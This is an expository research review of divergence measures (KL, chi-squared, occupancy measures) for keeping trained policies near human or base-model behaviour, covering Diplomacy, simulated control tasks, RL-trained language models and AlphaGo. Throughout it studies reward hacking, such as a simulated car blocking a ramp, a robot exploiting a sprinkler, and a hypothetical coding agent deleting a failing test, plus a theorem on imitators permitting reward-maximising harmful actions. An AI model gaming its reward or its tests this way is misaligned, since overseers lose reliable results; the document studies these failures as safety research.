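These divergences all measure distance from an imitation policy, so they measure distance from people only if the imitation is good. The chess imitation policy, Maia 1900, is weaker than the players it imitates, by hundreds of rating points according to Jacob and colleagues. Adding search moves the policy away from Maia but closer to people, lowering the mean surprisal of real human moves from 1.440 nats to 1.418. A divergence measured from Maia would therefore count ordinary human planning as a departure from human practice.

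The opposite error is more worrying for safety. Suppose the imitation policy in the three-action example gives the third action 10%, but people take it 1% of the time and split the rest two to one between the others. The piKL policy with λ = 0.5 is then 0.41 nats from the imitation policy but 1.39 nats from people. The piKL formula makes such errors worse because it multiplies the imitation policy's mistaken probability by a factor that grows with the action's value.

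One partial check is to measure how well each policy on the curve predicts human games that the imitation policy never trained on. If a policy diverges from the imitation policy but predicts those games better, at least some of the divergence corrects the imitation policy's mistakes. Like other tests on recorded human play, this check reveals little about actions that people never take.

The choice of human games also matters. The imitation policy for Diplodocus was trained on about 46,000 games from one website, including games in which players could talk, and it learned only from the moves of the higher-rated half of players. A policy close to it therefore plays like that group in particular.

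## Simulated control tasks: similar actions, different outcomes

Diplodocus gave its fleets ordinary orders that added up to a plan few people would follow. A policy that makes thousands of small decisions on its own can do the same. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studied a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. A policy tracks the patient's blood glucose and decides how much insulin to give. The true goal was the patient's health, but the training reward prioritized saving money on insulin. One policy chose doses much like the reference policy's but tended to give slightly less, and its patient's glucose was typically far outside the healthy range.

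### How small differences add up

A simpler case shows the arithmetic. Suppose a reference policy gives an extra dose half the time, and another policy gives one 60% of the time. The KL divergence at each step is

0.6 · ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.02 nats

A difference that looks negligible at a single step raises the expected number of extra doses from 50 to 60 over 100 steps. The reference's count has a standard deviation of 5, so the policy's average is two standard deviations above the reference's. The reference gives 60 or more extra doses in about 3% of episodes, and the policy does so in 54%.

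The divergences add up to 2.0 nats over the 100 steps. Over 1,000 steps, the total is 20 nats and the averages are more than six standard deviations apart, but the average divergence per step is still 0.02, so it doesn't reflect the change.

A large total divergence doesn't guarantee a different outcome, though. Suppose a second policy gives the extra dose 60% of the time on odd-numbered steps and 40% of the time on even-numbered ones. Its divergence is also 0.02 nats a step and 2.0 in total, but it gives 50 extra doses on average, just as the reference does. The total is an upper limit on how far the distribution of anything recorded about an episode, such as the number of doses, can diverge from its distribution under the reference. One has to look at the situations each policy reaches to learn whether the outcomes differ.

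### Occupancy measures

A policy's occupancy measure gives the share of its time that it spends in each situation, or state, taking each action there. Laidlaw and colleagues define it as

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s and aₜ = a) ]

The sum runs over the steps t, and 1(…) equals 1 when the policy is in state s and takes action a at that step, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, gives later steps less weight. Multiplying by 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. For some purposes, recording only the states is enough.

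A policy's occupancy measure μ determines its average reward, Σ μ(s, a) · R(s, a), where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore earn the same average reward under any such R, even one that nobody has specified.

Similar actions do not guarantee similar outcomes. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for almost any penalty on the average divergence between action probabilities, there is some task in which a policy does better than the reference policy on the penalised training objective but worse on the true one. Their proof uses a state that the policy cannot leave. For example, suppose a machine works until its operator presses the wrong button, and episodes last 100 steps on average. If the reference presses the button on 1% of steps and the policy on 2%, the divergence is only 0.004 nats each time the policy faces the choice,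 but the machine works for a third of the time instead of half. If episodes were ten times as long and both policies pressed the button a tenth as often, the divergence at each choice would fall to 0.0004 nats, but the loss of working time would be the same. The total divergence over an episode would stay at about 0.13 nats, so the proof depends on penalising the average rather than the total.

### Estimating the divergence from trajectories

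Counting visits works only when states repeat. In the glucose simulation a state is a list of 96 numbers, which hardly ever recurs exactly. Laidlaw and colleagues instead run both policies, collect equal numbers of state-action pairs from each, and train a second network, the discriminator, to guess which policy produced each pair. If one kind of pair turns up 30 times in the policy's sample and 10 times in the reference's, the best guess is a 75% chance that it came from the policy. The odds are 3 to 1, which is also the ratio of the two occupancy measures for that pair. Writing ρ for this ratio, and averaging over the policy's own pairs:

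KL(μ_policy‖μ_reference) = average of ln ρ

χ²(μ_policy‖μ_reference) = average of ρ − 1

The second quantity is the chi-squared divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the discriminator's output closely matched the correct values in the glucose simulation.

The estimate is less reliable for states that the reference rarely visits. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that the original method updates the discriminator only a few times per round of policy training. They found that the resulting policies still spent time in states the reference never visits, and that training the discriminator longer substantially reduced this. They detected no such states in the glucose simulation or in a pandemic simulation, but warn that the discriminator may have missed them.

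Liu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the discriminator's error that shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes about sixteen times as many samples. The bound is also an average over the states the reference visits, so it guarantees nothing about other states.

### Why chi-squared divergence penalises rare states more

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio ρ, while chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself. Suppose a policy spends 1% of its time in a state that the reference enters once in 100,000 steps, and otherwise behaves like the reference. In that state, ρ is 1,000. The KL divergence is 0.06 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 10. If the reference entered the state once in a million steps, the KL divergence would rise to 0.08 and the chi-squared divergence to 100.

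This makes chi-squared divergence a good penalty for keeping a policy out of unfamiliar states. It is less reliable as a measurement, because a few thousand recorded steps can't distinguish one visit in 100,000 from one in a million, and the divergence changes tenfold between them. To stabilise training, Laidlaw and colleagues had to cap the discriminator's contribution to the reward and discard the most extreme 1% of values at each end when they estimated the divergence. Discarding those values in a measurement could remove every visit to the rare state in this example, so such visits need to be counted separately.

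### Penalising actions or penalising occupancy

Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies to maximise the training reward minus a penalty for departing from a reference, much as piKL does. They compared penalties on action probabilities with penalties on occupancy, using both kinds of divergence, in four control tasks:

- In the glucose task, the reference imitates a standard automatic insulin controller.
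- In the traffic task, the policy controls a few cars among simulated human drivers where a ramp joins a highway. The training reward is average speed, and the true reward is a short commute. Without a penalty, a car stops on the ramp forever and blocks the cars behind it, so that highway traffic can speed past. The reference imitates a standard formula for human driving.
- In the pandemic task, the policy sets the level of lockdown, and the training reward leaves out the political cost. The reference imitates a mixture of real governments' strategies and hand-written ones.
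- In the tomato task, a robot waters plants on a small grid. One square has a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. The reference is a policy trained on the true reward, with 10% random actions added.

Only the traffic and pandemic references are closely related to human practice, so the results mainly concern how to measure distance from any reference. The table shows the median true reward (higher is better) over five runs with the best version and weight of the penalty.

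| Task | Reference | No penalty | Action penalty | Occupancy penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In the glucose task, the action penalty did not produce a policy better than the reference at any weight, while the occupancy penalty recovered most of the possible improvement. In traffic the two penalties did almost equally well, perhaps because stopping on a ramp is itself an unusual action, which a comparison of actions can detect. The choice of what to record also mattered. With chi-squared divergence, counting states alone worked better than counting states and actions in the pandemic task (−10.68 against −11.17), but in traffic counting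 states alone was hardly better than the reference (−2.18 against −2.28).

These figures overstate how well both kinds of penalty would work in practice, because the researchers chose the best weight using the true reward. As Liu and colleagues note, a developer who doesn't know the true reward can't do that. Some of the less successful runs are also hard to explain. A very heavy penalty should return the policy to the reference, but with the heaviest occupancy penalties based on KL divergence, the glucose policies scored around −120, well below the reference's −72.6. Errors in the discriminator may partly explain this.

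A fifth test used a chatbot, for which penalties on actions and on occupancy are equivalent, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared only the two divergences, chi-squared and KL. The five models trained with the chi-squared penalty won 52–54% of comparisons against the chatbot's starting version. The median model trained with the KL penalty did about as well, but one of the five won only 12%.

### Useful and harmful departures

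Distance from a reference doesn't show whether a departure is an improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues' main theorem makes a related point. Let r be the correlation between the training reward and the true reward in the states and actions of the reference. If gains are in standard deviations under the reference, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [training gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

With r = 0.8, the theorem guarantees true improvement only if the training reward rises by more than 0.6 standard deviations at a chi-squared divergence of 1, or more than 1.9 at a divergence of 10. A policy that falls short may still be better than the reference, because the divergence only determines how much apparent improvement one should discount.

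In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested whether an occupancy penalty can separate good departures from bad ones. In each of four small grid worlds, they trained a safe reference policy, a policy that exploits a flaw in the training reward, and a better policy trained on the true reward. They then scored each policy by its training reward minus a penalty of λ times its distance from the reference, and checked whether any value of λ would rank the better policy above the other two.

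Suppose the reference earns a training reward of 10, the better policy earns 14 at a distance of 2, and the exploit earns 30 at a distance of 4. The weight on distance, λ, must be below (14 − 10)/2 = 2 to rank the better policy above the reference, but above (30 − 14)/(4 − 2) = 8 to rank it above the exploit, so no weight does both. In general, a suitable weight exists only if the better policy gains more training reward per unit of distance than the exploit does. If the two are equally far from the reference, no weight works, because both receive the same penalty and the exploit earns more training reward.

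The table shows the share of ten runs in which a suitable weight existed. The researchers turned each trained network into a policy in two ways. One makes actions with higher estimated value more likely, and the other takes the best action 95% of the time and otherwise acts at random.

| Policy and divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
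| Graded by value, square root of χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Graded by value, KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Mostly best action, square root of χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| Mostly best action, KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In Rocks and Diamonds, the agent should collect diamonds and avoid rocks, but a switch makes each rock appear to be worth ten diamonds. No weight worked in any run of this task. Whatever the exploit's distance was, it was too small to offset the extra training reward the exploit earned.

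This is a serious objection to relying on distance, but Opryshko and colleagues only ranked three finished policies. Training new ones with the penalty might have found something in between. Laidlaw and colleagues did train with it in their own tomato task and got an excellent result, but their reference was already a good policy with some random actions added, so the better policy was close by. In Opryshko and colleagues' grid worlds, the reference had learned in a version of the task without the exploit and was sometimes far from the best policy. An occupancy penalty seems to work when good behaviour lies near the reference, but a developer may not know in advance whether it does.

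Another approach is to have people compare the trained policy's behavior with the reference's. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) pair trajectories from the two policies, ask which is better, and use the answers to correct the training reward. In versions of the same four control tasks, the resulting policies outperformed the references, even where the occupancy penalties they tried failed because the reference was too weak. However, the judgments were simulated from the true reward, and real people would make mistakes, especially over episodes as long as the glucose task's 5,760 steps.

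### What counts as a state for a language-model agent

An occupancy measure can detect a difference in outcomes only if different routes can lead to the same state. A language model's state is usually defined as all the text so far, and only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in this case the KL divergence between two models' occupancy measures is the sum of the divergences at each token.

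They expected the two to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, but whether they do depends on how a state is defined. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) defines a state as the instructions plus every action and observation so far. The environment's responses to a given action have the same probabilities under both policies, so those probabilities cancel out of the ratio ρ and leave only the action probabilities. With this definition, the two dosing policies described earlier would be equally far from the reference, although only one changes the number of doses.

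Full histories also make estimation from samples difficult. No two long trajectories are the same, so a discriminator could tell agents apart by their phrasing rather than by what they did. Adding up exact token probabilities avoids this problem when the reference is another language model, but those probabilities aren't available for people.

Researchers who train agents have begun to divide histories differently. In *State-OPD* (2026), a teacher model evaluates a student's next response from the state of the interaction, without reading the student's earlier reasoning. A measure built on this idea could treat two attempts as being in the same state even if the agents had reasoned differently to get there. *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (2026) treats all the reasoning and action in one turn as a single unit, which shortens the sequence but keeps the whole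 history. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) defines occupancy within one turn, starting both policies from the same history. A measure defined this way would miss the effect in the dosing example, where each decision is nearly normal and the difference builds up across turns.

To compare an agent with people, a state probably has to describe the work itself. For a programming agent, it might list which files have changed, which tests pass and what the agent has permission to do. Human programmers leave records of the first two, and many histories lead to the same description. What the state includes determines which departures are visible. If it records only whether the tests pass, an agent that deletes a failing test ends up in the same state as one that repairs the code. Adding the list of changed files separates them, but adding the exact text of every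 file would make almost every state unique again. One could compute the divergence at several levels of detail. An agent that is far from people in its exact text but close in which files it changes and which tests pass may differ from them mostly in wording.

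## Language models after reinforcement learning: distance from the base model

When the reference is another language model, both models give an exact probability for every token. A researcher can therefore compute the distance between a trained model and its base directly from the text the trained model writes, without deciding what counts as a state or training a discriminator.

### From tokens to whole responses

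Suppose a trained model writes a three-token response, giving the tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. Given the same text, the base model gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.4. The log ratio at each token is the natural logarithm of the trained model's probability minus that of the base model's. Here the log ratios are 0, 2.30 and 0.69, and they add up to 3.00. The probability of the whole response is the product of its token probabilities, which is 0.36 for the trained model and 0.018 for the base model. The ratio of these is 20, and ln 20 is 3.00.

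The response-level KL divergence is the average of this sum over many responses drawn from the trained model. Dividing by the number of tokens gives the average divergence per token.

The sum for a single response can be negative, which makes the estimate noisy. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compare the plain log ratio, K1, with a popular alternative, K3. For each token, K3 is r − 1 − ln r, where r is the base model's probability divided by the trained model's. K3 is never negative, has the same average as K1, and usually varies less when the two models are close. It can fail badly when they are far apart. If the trained model writes a token to which it gave a probability of 0.1% and the base model gives 90%, K1 is −6.8 but K3 is 892. The developers of the coding model Composer 2 went back to K1 because of this problem, according to the *Composer 2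 Technical Report* (2026).

In training, the divergence serves as a penalty. The model maximises

average reward − β · KL(policy‖reference)

which is the trade-off piKL makes in Diplomacy, with β in place of λ. Developers traditionally subtracted the penalty from the reward, as Lambert explains. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, a method that compares several responses to the same question with one another, and moved the penalty into the loss, the quantity that training reduces directly.

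Shah and colleagues found that the choice of KL estimator, and whether it is placed in the reward or the loss, can change or even cancel the penalty. K1 gives updates that are correct on average when placed in the reward, but in the loss its effect averages out to zero at any β, so nothing pulls the model back toward the reference. Training collapsed with K3 in the reward but was stable with K3 in the loss, the usual choice in GRPO, although those updates don't quite follow the intended penalty. The β in a published recipe is therefore poor evidence of how close a model stayed to its base.

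### Whether recent recipes keep the penalty

In their paper on imitation and reinforcement learning, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models are trained with a KL penalty toward a purely predictive model. Several recent recipes no longer fit that description. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes removing the penalty as common practice and reports that doing so neither destabilised training nor led the model to over-optimise its reward. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) kept a corrected version of the penalty but found that a weak one, or none, could work better in fields such as mathematics. The five training runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), which include runs on software engineering and tool use, had no KL term.

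Other developers use KL divergence for distillation instead. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training more than ten specialist models with reinforcement learning, then training a single model to minimise its divergence from the specialists on its own text. This pulls the final model toward policies that reinforcement learning has already changed. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) also combines reinforcement learning with this kind of distillation. A small KL divergence in a training report may therefore not measure distance from a base model.

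Keeping the penalty doesn't ensure stable training either. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) reports a run with β set to 0.001 in which the reward crashed to zero around step 900. The suggested reason is that the penalty limits the average deviation but doesn't suppress the individual updates that cause the crash. In a different setup, a sufficiently strong penalty prevented collapse.

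### What 4.6 nats can mean

Suppose a base model solves a problem 1% of the time. Running it repeatedly and returning the first correct answer gives a perfect solver, which needs 100 attempts on average. The solver returns only the base model's correct answers and keeps their relative probabilities, but each is 100 times more probable than before. Every response it returns therefore has a log ratio of ln 100, so the KL divergence from the base model is about 4.6 nats.

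Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this solver the filtered model. If the base model gives a response y the probability a(y), and its correct responses have a total probability of A, then

filtered(y) = a(y)/A if y is correct, and 0 otherwise

The divergence from the base model is −ln A, and Dymetman shows that no other policy that is always correct has a smaller one. In this example, a policy must diverge by at least 4.6 nats to be perfectly accurate. The piKL curve similarly gives the smallest departure required for a given strength.

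A similar minimum exists for imperfect models. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) splits the divergence into parts. If the success rate rises from s₀ to s, then

KL(policy‖base) = s · ln(s/s₀) + (1 − s) · ln[(1 − s)/(1 − s₀)] + s · KL(correct answers) + (1 − s) · KL(wrong answers)

The first two terms depend only on the success rates. The last two compare the trained model's correct answers with the base model's, and its wrong answers with the base model's. Raising the success rate from 1% to 90% requires a divergence of at least 3.8 nats, and anything above that comes from changes in which correct answers and which wrong answers the model gives.

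The table applies this to three trained models that always answer correctly.

| Trained model | From solving more often | From changing the mix of solutions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base solves 1%; same mix of solutions as the base | 4.61 | 0 | 4.61 |
| Base solves 1%, in ten equally likely ways; always uses one of them | 4.61 | 2.30 | 6.91 |
| Base solves 50%; 5% of answers use a method that appears in one base response in a million | 0.69 | 0.46 | 1.15 |

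The last model is the only one with a method that the base model practically never uses, yet ranking the models by KL divergence would put it closest to the base by far. The split in the table helps, but finding the method would still require reading the solutions.

Training with a weak penalty should in principle lead to the filtered model, because the best policy approaches that model as β approaches zero. Dymetman argues that real networks tend not to reach it, because repeating one correct answer is much easier to learn than reproducing the base model's whole range of correct answers. He demonstrates this with three-token sequences, which count as correct when the first and last tokens match. The trained policy sees only the previous token, so it can't reproduce the filtered model. With β at 0.1, it wrote the same sequence 97% of the time. A policy of the same kind fitted to the filtered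 model kept more variety, but only 39% of its sequences were correct, hardly better than the base model's 35%.

Larger models lose variety too. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, found that models trained with the usual penalty, or with none, solved only about 85% of the problems they could solve before training. To counter this, they reverse the direction of the divergence. On problems the starting model already solves almost every time, they penalise KL(reference‖policy), which grows when the trained model stops producing solutions that the reference produces. They apply no penalty on harder problems. The resulting models kept several styles of solution, whereas models trained with the usual penalty kept only one.

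The reversed divergence is an informative measure only if it compares just the models' correct answers. If incorrect answers are included, it is infinite even for the filtered model, because that model never makes the base model's mistakes. Among correct answers, it is zero for the first model in the table and infinite for the second, which has dropped nine of the ten solutions.

### A few tokens and most of the gain

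In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested which of a trained model's token choices matter. They used Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, and a version they had trained on mathematics problems with GRPO. On 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, training raised the share of correct attempts from 10.0% to 19.3%.

The two models then wrote responses together. At each position, both models received the text so far. If they had the same top choice for the next token, the program sampled from the base model. If their top choices differed, it used the trained model's top choice. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens, and the success rate reached 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training (95% interval from 77% to 109%). On an easier set of problems, the same procedure recovered between 87% and 107% of the gain for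 three pairs of models.

The 4% of tokens taken from the trained model also changed the rest of the response, because the base model continued from text that included them. The combined responses averaged 6,217 tokens, compared with 3,248 for the base model alone and 6,504 for the trained model.

An average over tokens can hide large differences concentrated in a few tokens. A response of 6,217 tokens contains about 250 borrowed ones. If each contributed 1 nat and the others nothing, the total would be about 250 nats, but the average would be only 0.04 nats per token, which looks negligible. The average can even hide an important difference in a single token. The trained model habitually opens with "Alright", and forcing the base model to begin with that word, with no other help, recovered 35% of the gain. If the base model would have chosen it once in a hundred responses, the log ratio is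 4.6 nats, which adds less than 0.001 nats per token to the average over a response of 6,000 tokens.

Totals have the opposite weakness of including changes that may not matter. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 successful joint responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. About three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. Only 2.6% involved the opening and pausing words, such as "Wait", that people associate with trained reasoners. A token's log ratio measures how much its probability changed, which may not match how much the token affected the solution.

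Zhang and colleagues measured the effect directly by swapping tokens. When they used the base model's top choice at the points of disagreement, after the same opening word, success was 14.7% instead of 18.4%, so the trained model's particular choices mattered. Imitating the trained model's habits by rule was worse than leaving the base model unchanged, and forcing "Wait" wherever the base model started a new heading after a formula cut success to 4.5%.

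Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team had reported a similar pattern in larger models in *Sparse but Critical* (2026). In text written by the trained models, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the base model was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for a model trained without a KL penalty, and at more than 98% for one trained under tighter limits. Training on example answers changed far more positions. Replacing a few of the choices in the trained model's text with the base model's was enough to lower its performance to the base model's level.

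The high share of unchanged positions partly reflects how the team measured it. The base model was given the trained model's text, and after an unusual opening it may assign high probability to the continuation, as it did with the silent teacher. Agreement at 98% of positions means that the two models would mostly continue this text in the same way, but the base model might never have started it on its own.

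### New solutions or likelier ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model solutions that its base could not find, or only makes those the base could already find more likely. The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If the trained model is ahead on one attempt but the base model catches up over hundreds, training has mostly made the model more reliable. Zhang and colleagues recount that Yue and colleagues found this pattern in 2025. Another group argued that sufficiently long training extends what a model can solve.

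Zhang and colleagues' own results are among the best recent evidence that solutions only become likelier:

| Share of 120 problems solved | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, writing jointly | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8% | 38.6% | 50.2% | 68.3% |
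| Qwen3-8B, trained | 28.3% | 50.1% | 57.4% | 66.8% |

At 256 attempts, the trained models no longer outperform their base models. This is consistent with the Qwen Pilot Team's finding that training mostly moved probability among tokens that were already candidates.

There is less support for the simplest version of this view, that training just sharpens the base model's preferences. Zhang and colleagues tested sharpening directly with a sampler designed to favour responses to which the base model already assigns high probability. It gained 2 to 4 percentage points on the easier problems but gave no consistent gain on the AIME. The joint responses are a further complication, because at 256 attempts they solved significantly more problems than the trained model did. The trained model's choices can therefore be more useful than its own pass@k suggests. The joint responses' lead over the base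 model could still be due to chance, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that training created new lines of reasoning.

Evidence on the other side comes from agents that use tools. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions need chained searches. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the agent must first identify the director. The researchers gave each model 64 attempts per question, with up to five rounds of searching in each, and counted the questions it answered at least once.

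| Task (100 questions each) | Before training | After reinforcement learning | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Two chained searches | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On chained searches, the trained agent's lead grew with the number of attempts, whereas in mathematics it shrank. Training on worked examples of the same questions lowered the score to 73.

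Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what an agent can do, but the counts are small. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five gained to one lost would occur 22% of the time. Pooling both kinds of search question gives ten to two, which would occur 4% of the time, so there is probably some real effect. It is less clear that the gained questions were out of reach before training, because a model that solves a question 1% of the time would still fail all 64 attempts in 53% of cases. The starting model had also already been through instruction tuning, so it was not a true base model.

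Much of the disagreement is about what "out of reach" means. A language model normally gives every possible text some probability, so no solution is impossible for it. In k attempts, we can expect to see solutions whose total probability is about 1/k or more, that is, a surprisal of up to about ln k nats. For 256 attempts, this limit is about 5.5 nats. A solution at 20 nats would take nearly 500 million attempts on average.

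This may be why the two sides find different things in different tasks. Suppose a task takes ten steps, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It would complete the whole task about once in ten billion attempts, a surprisal of 23 nats. Training that made every step reliable would produce a result the base model almost never reaches, using only steps it already takes one time in ten. As with the delivery van, the plan can be new even if none of the actions is. Zhai and colleagues' analysis is consistent with this. They attribute the gain to a shift toward strategies the model already had, and find that the improvement lies mostly in how it uses retrieved information.

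All of these models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters in the pass@k comparisons, and their training was short, so the results are weak evidence about much longer training of much larger models. The *Composer 2 Technical Report*, which covers large-scale training on coding tasks, found no trade-off between average performance and the best of several attempts, so a loss of range isn't inevitable.

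### The base model as a stand-in for people

Even an exact distance from the base model is informative about human practice only if the base model is a good model of people. In many psychology experiments, the base model predicts people better than post-trained models do, but those experiments tested things people did. The safety argument concerns things people wouldn't do, and, worryingly, the filtering arithmetic from the 1% example applies to those too. With a budget of 10 nats, a trained model can do in every conversation something its base does in one out of 22,000, whether that is finding a hard proof or ignoring the person it is talking to.

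It therefore matters how much probability an imitator gives to behaviour its subjects would never show. According to the theorem of Cohen and colleagues mentioned earlier, an ideal Bayesian imitator must give some of this behaviour a surprising amount of probability. The imitator starts by giving each computable explanation of the human record a weight that halves with every additional bit in its program. It then shifts weight toward explanations that predict the record well.

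The proof pairs every explanation with a second one that makes the same predictions until a simple event that has never happened in the record, such as the first action that sends an email to the White House. After the event, the second explanation predicts the actions of a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. Its program is longer because it has to describe the event, the reward and a search for such a policy. If this takes 100 extra bits, the second explanation starts with at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the original's weight. No amount of human data can change that ratio, because the two make identical predictions until the event.

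Once the event happens, the twins together hold at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the imitator's weight, and all of them predict the reward-seeking policy. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the probability that this policy gives it. This means the policy's total divergence from the imitator can't exceed 100 × ln 2, or about 69 nats, for the rest of the agent's existence. Over a million actions, that averages less than 0.0001 nats per action. The policy's divergence from the people in the record can still be infinite, because there may be no chance that they would ever behave this way.

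More data helps a little, because it leaves fewer simple events that haven't happened yet. But this benefit grows extremely slowly, as Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

The theorem shows that such a policy exists but not that training will find it, and the ideal imitator can't be computed. The result also matters only where earning nearly the maximum reward would be bad. Cohen and colleagues ran the silent-teacher experiment to check whether a real language model has the same weakness. They first tried an ordinary fixed-weight penalty on distance from the base model, but it was either too weak to restrain the policy once it found a rewarding strategy or so strong that the policy learned nothing. They therefore designed a network whose total distance from the base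 model can't exceed a fixed limit.

Like the policy in the proof, the silent teacher incurred most of its divergence from the base model at the start. At 20 nats, it also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation and again added divergence essentially only once. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the base model's teacher over the 20-nat one 89% of the time and over the 10-nat one 85% of the time. It also rated the base model's teacher more complex or unpredictable than the 20-nat one 96% of the time.

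These results support the claim that once a simple, initially unlikely pattern has begun, continuing it adds little to the policy's distance from the base model, but they don't test the whole argument. In the theorem, the harmful policy is simple because "maximise reward" is a short instruction, whereas silence is simple for reasons unrelated to reward and happened to score well. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this. They also discarded one of their four 10-nat runs because its policy had not learned to earn much reward, so the results show how successful optimisation uses a budget but not how often optimisation succeeds.

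Replacing KL divergence with another distance could make matters worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a cap on this distance, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise expected reward, even if the reference is a perfect copy of a trustworthy person. Moving 1% of probability to an action adds the same amount to the distance whether people take that action often or never. KL divergence at least increases more for rarer actions, and becomes infinite if the reference gives the action zero probability.

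Their remedy is to replace the reference with the cautious imitator described earlier, which gives each action the lowest probability that any well-supported explanation gives it. Suppose two explanations of a teacher's behaviour remain credible. One gives answering 70%, asking a question 30% and staying silent 0%, and the other gives them 60%, 10% and 30%. The cautious imitator assigns 60%, 10% and 0%, so any policy that sometimes stays silent has an infinite divergence from it. These probabilities add up to 70%, and the imitator asks a person what to do the remaining 30% of the time.

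The imitator's caution depends on a threshold for dropping explanations that have little weight. The guarantee requires the true explanation of human behaviour to stay above the threshold, so a stronger guarantee needs a lower threshold. This keeps more explanations, which leads to more disagreement and more requests for help. Cohen and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking, taken over all time, is finite, so requests must eventually become rare. The explanations may sometimes disagree so much that no policy is close to the imitator, and an agent held this close to human behaviour may give up some superhuman performance.

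Nobody has yet tested the proposal on a language model. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend using a group of separately trained models to approximate the imitator where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every plausible explanation. If such a group were used to measure departure from human practice, it would tend to overstate it. A large divergence from the group might mean only that its members disagree about what people would do. A small divergence would be reassuring if the group included a good model of people.

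## Go: novelty against the historical record

### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone on the side facing the centre. Google estimated the chance of a person playing that move at 1 in 10,000.

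According to a textbook published by Manning, Michael Redmond, a professional commentating on the game, briefly took the stone off his demonstration board while he checked that he had the right move. Lee spent 12 minutes on his reply. Quartz's *It's not a human move* reported that some observers thought the program had malfunctioned. A professional quoted by Google Arts & Culture said the move went against all conventional teaching. He was apparently Fan Hui, whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 the year before.

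The figure of 1 in 10,000 is a model's estimate, because nobody has a record of 10,000 people facing that position. Google attributes it to "our data" and the quoted professional to AlphaGo's calculations. Neither identifies the network that produced it, but AlphaGo had one that could have. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that AlphaGo's policy network first learned to predict expert moves and was then trained further by reinforcement learning. Okun, who reported from a Go summit in Wuzhen in 2017, puts the training data at hundreds of thousands of games by skilled players. If the figure comes from the network before reinforcement learning, it is a surprisal of 9.2 nats under a human-policy model. If it comes from the later version, it estimates human play less directly.

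AlphaGo could choose a move that its network rated so unlikely because its tree search increasingly favours moves that lead to good positions, even if the network initially gave them a low probability.

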